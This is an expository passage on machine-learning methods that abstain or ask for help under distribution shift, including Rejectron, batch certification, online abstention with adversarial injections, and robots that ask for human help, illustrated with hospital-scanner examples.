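A learner can abstain less often if it sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that such a learner can handle test inputs of any kind, provided the true rule belongs to a known family and stays the same after the shift. The guarantee therefore covers covariate shift of any size, including scans from an unknown scanner C, but not a change in what a bright patch means.

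In the adversarial version, the learner fits a classifier $h$ to $n$ labelled source cases. Nature then draws $n$ test inputs from the source, and an adversary who knows everything so far, including $h$, replaces as many of them as it likes. The learner sees the resulting inputs without labels and chooses the set $S$ of inputs it will answer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the adversary does, the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly and the share of the original test inputs that it would reject are both at most

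$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds $d$ is 1, because no threshold gives 1 to a lower input and 0 to a higher one. With 10,000 source cases and $\delta = 5\%$, $\varepsilon$ is 5.4% for thresholds and 17% for a family with $d = 10$. With $d = 1{,}000$ the formula gives more than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for large neural networks. A similar theorem, with larger constants, covers future cases from any target distribution $Q$.

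The algorithm that achieves this is Rejectron.

1. Fit $h$ to the labelled source cases.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every source case, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

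In the threshold example, suppose $h$ has its threshold at 0.5 and 30% of the test inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 fits the source equally well but disagrees with $h$ on all of those inputs, so Rejectron rejects that range. If only 1% of the test inputs lay there, Rejectron would answer them and risk a few mistakes, whereas the unanimous learner would abstain.

The true rule agrees with $h$ on every source case, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm could not have stopped, so errors are rare. Rejectron also rarely rejects source cases, because it accepts all $n$ cases it trained on, and a fairly simple rule that does this will probably accept most new cases from the same source.

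Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 18 in the threshold example. Step 2 needs one fit to an artificial dataset containing $n+1$ copies of each source case, with the label that $h$ gives it, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of the label that $h$ gives it. With 10,000 source cases, the dataset has about 100 million cases, though weights can replace the copies. Each fit must also find a rule with the fewest possible errors, which is computationally intractable for many simple families of rules.

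The theorem limits wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, so the error rate among answered inputs can be much higher. If the learner answers a tenth of the inputs and errs on 5% of the total, half of its answers are wrong. The theorem also doesn't limit abstentions on the target, because a learner may be right to reject every scan from scanner C. The hospital can bound the abstention rate on familiar inputs. If no input is more than eight times as common in the target as in the source, a learner that rejects 1% of source scans rejects at most 8% of target scans.

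Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the square root in the formula is unavoidable, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many cases. The guarantee is weaker still when no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule errs on 2% of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below 5%.

In experiments, a classifier trained on eight lower-case letters was tested on sets in which half the images were either capital letters or near copies of images it had misclassified. A simplified method rejected test images that a second classifier could tell apart from the training images, and kept both errors and rejections low. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that does not use the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals but 77% with the near copies. The near copies all came from eight originals, so they were unusually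 easy to pick out as a group.

### Certifying or rejecting a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole batch. The learner must satisfy two conditions with high probability. If it accepts the batch, its classifier's target error is at most $\varepsilon$ (soundness), and it accepts if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs (completeness).

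For thresholds, the learner can accept when few test inputs lie in the gap. For more complicated rules, it can compare the moments (average products) of the input numbers on the source and target. Suppose low-degree polynomials approximate the true rule closely enough, and the learner fits one to the source labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, a close fit on the source is also a close fit on the target. But the number of moments grows quickly with degree. With 100 input numbers, there are 5,151 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

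For halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, combining both techniques is much faster than using moments alone when the source inputs are normally distributed. The running time is the number of inputs raised to a power that grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, these powers are about 5 and 10,000, ignoring constants. But some families that are feasible to learn without a shift take far longer to certify.

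Completeness is a weak guarantee because it allows the learner to reject a batch after a harmless change, such as sending every patient to scanner A. The hospital then gets no answers for that batch, even for familiar scans.

Efficient methods now exist for more models and for rejecting individual inputs, if the training inputs are well behaved. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete halfspace algorithms that can reject individual inputs and keep running time manageable as inputs are added. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for certifying neural networks, including a fast one for networks with one hidden layer.

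Rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting single cases when nothing is assumed about the training inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how to convert any batch method into an individual one. A rejection by the batch method is evidence that source and target inputs differ, which the conversion uses to divide the inputs into regions. It keeps the method's answers in regions where the method accepts, and abstains in regions that contain almost only target cases. Earlier work had shown that individual rejection is computationally hard in general, even for halfspaces, so batch rejection must be hard too. The hardness disappears for halfspaces if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request the label of any input it chooses. A hospital can seldom do this, because a made-up scan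 has no patient to biopsy.

Research on imperfect rules is less settled. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the share of wrong answers by the best rule's target error, plus $R$ times the sum of that rule's source error and the fitted classifier's source error, plus a small $\varepsilon$, where $R$ is greater than 1. If the best rule has 1% error on both source and target, the fitted classifier has 2% source error, and $R = 5$, the bound is 16% plus $\varepsilon$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that, for halfspaces, known limits on the speed of ordinary learning do not directly apply to certification.

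### Abstaining as cases arrive

A hospital that must answer each scan as it arrives cannot wait to collect a test set. Goel and colleagues study a stream of $T$ cases. Most may come from a fixed "clean" distribution, but an adversary can inject any number of others, and the learner does not know which ones were injected. The true labels of all cases follow one fixed rule from a known family. The learner is penalised for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only on clean cases.

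For thresholds, a learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes and rarely abstains on clean cases. A clean case can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than all earlier clean cases on its side. If there are $n$ clean cases so far, including the new one, the chance of this is at most $2/n$, because every order of the cases is equally likely. Adding up these chances gives an expected total of at most about 19 abstentions in 10,000 clean cases.

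For richer families of rules, the learner measures how much uncertainty each possible label would leave. The measure is the chance that the remaining rules could still give every combination of labels to a few random clean cases. If both labels would leave much uncertainty, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake eliminates many rules. On clean cases, one label usually leaves much less uncertainty, so the learner seldom abstains.

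This method requires knowing the clean distribution. With $d = 10$ and 10,000 cases, it makes on average at most about 920 mistakes and 60 abstentions on clean cases. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines all the measures of uncertainty into one, which reduces these limits to about 320 mistakes and two abstentions.

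If the clean distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes its injections in advance, the learner must trade off mistakes against abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues show that it can limit mistakes to the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and clean abstentions to the order of $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. They also prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every family. With $d = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$ cases, setting $\alpha = 1/2$ limits mistakes and clean abstentions to about 100 each, ignoring constants. The best earlier result for general families was of the order of 1,000. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, corrects parts of the original argument for unknown distributions.

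### Robots and agents that ask for help

A robot that abstains from one action still has to do something, and it can ask a person for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses conformal prediction sets to decide when to ask. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

1. A language model compares possible next steps and gives each a probability.
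2. The robot forms a conformal prediction set from these steps, with a threshold that its developers have calibrated on earlier tasks.
3. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal one and 10% to fetching a plate, and the threshold is 15%, the robot asks the person to choose between the two bowls. With 90% coverage, the robot takes the right step at least 90% of the time, provided that the person always chooses correctly and the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks. If the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, success could fall to 85.5%. In a ten-step plan, independent 90% guarantees for each step would give only a 35% chance of complete success, so developers have to calibrate whole plans.

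A robot with a poor language model may reach a 90% success rate only by asking about almost everything. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible, to reduce unnecessary questions. But an unfamiliar kitchen may break the assumption that new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration data, and the robot may then fail to ask when it needs help.

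When an agent acts, its mistakes can also be irreversible. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of behaviour, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this works only if no mistake is catastrophic. For example, if one of two identical buttons destroys the robot that presses it, a robot that learns by trial and error has a 50% chance of being destroyed on its first press.

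In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. It has to generalise because, with infinitely many possible situations, it may never meet the same one twice. They prove that the number of questions and the regret, which is the total reward lost, both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If both grew like a square root, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. With regret that low, the probability of an early catastrophe that forfeited nearly all the reward from 10,000 steps could be only about 1%. The result concerns the long run and depends on the mentor being competent and on similar situations needing similar actions.

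Experiments show that it is hard for an agent to know when to ask for help. In work first published in 2024, Trinh, Plaut and others used a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so an agent could not tell whether its goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin was placed elsewhere, a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level worked better than sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

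In 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested quitting as an alternative to asking for help in agents based on language models. Adding an instruction to quit if the agent could not rule out harmful consequences raised the average safety rating by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

### When help is slow, costly or wrong

Asking makes sense only if the person is likely enough to do better. Let a mistake cost $L$, let asking cost $k$, and let $p$ and $h$ be the error rates of the system and the human. Asking is worthwhile if

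$$pL > hL + k.$$

Suppose the hospital's doctors err on 10% of scans and a mistake is 20 times as bad as a consultation. The classifier should then refer a scan to a doctor when its own chance of error is above 15%, so it should refer scans from B (30%) but not those from A (5%).

A change in distribution increases the demand for help. If B's share of 1,000 daily scans rises from 10% to 80%, the number of questions rises from 100 to 800 a day. If doctors can answer them all, the overall error rate is 9%, compared with 25% without help. If they can answer only 300 and the classifier decides the rest, the error rate is 19%. A hospital that plans its staffing from last year's abstention rate may therefore lose most of the benefit when the scanners change.

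Abstention can also burden some people more than others. If one clinic uses only scanner B, all its patients wait for a doctor. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a model may abstain more often on groups with little training data, and that developers may use abstention as an excuse not to collect better data. Their example is face classifiers that are much less accurate for people with dark skin. In that case, they recommend collecting more diverse data or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

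Sometimes no form of abstention is safe. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should hand control to the driver in weather outside its training. But at 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. Stopping at once could cause a collision from behind. The car needs a fallback that works without help, such as slowing down and pulling over, and it must start while its sensors can still detect the road well enough to finish.
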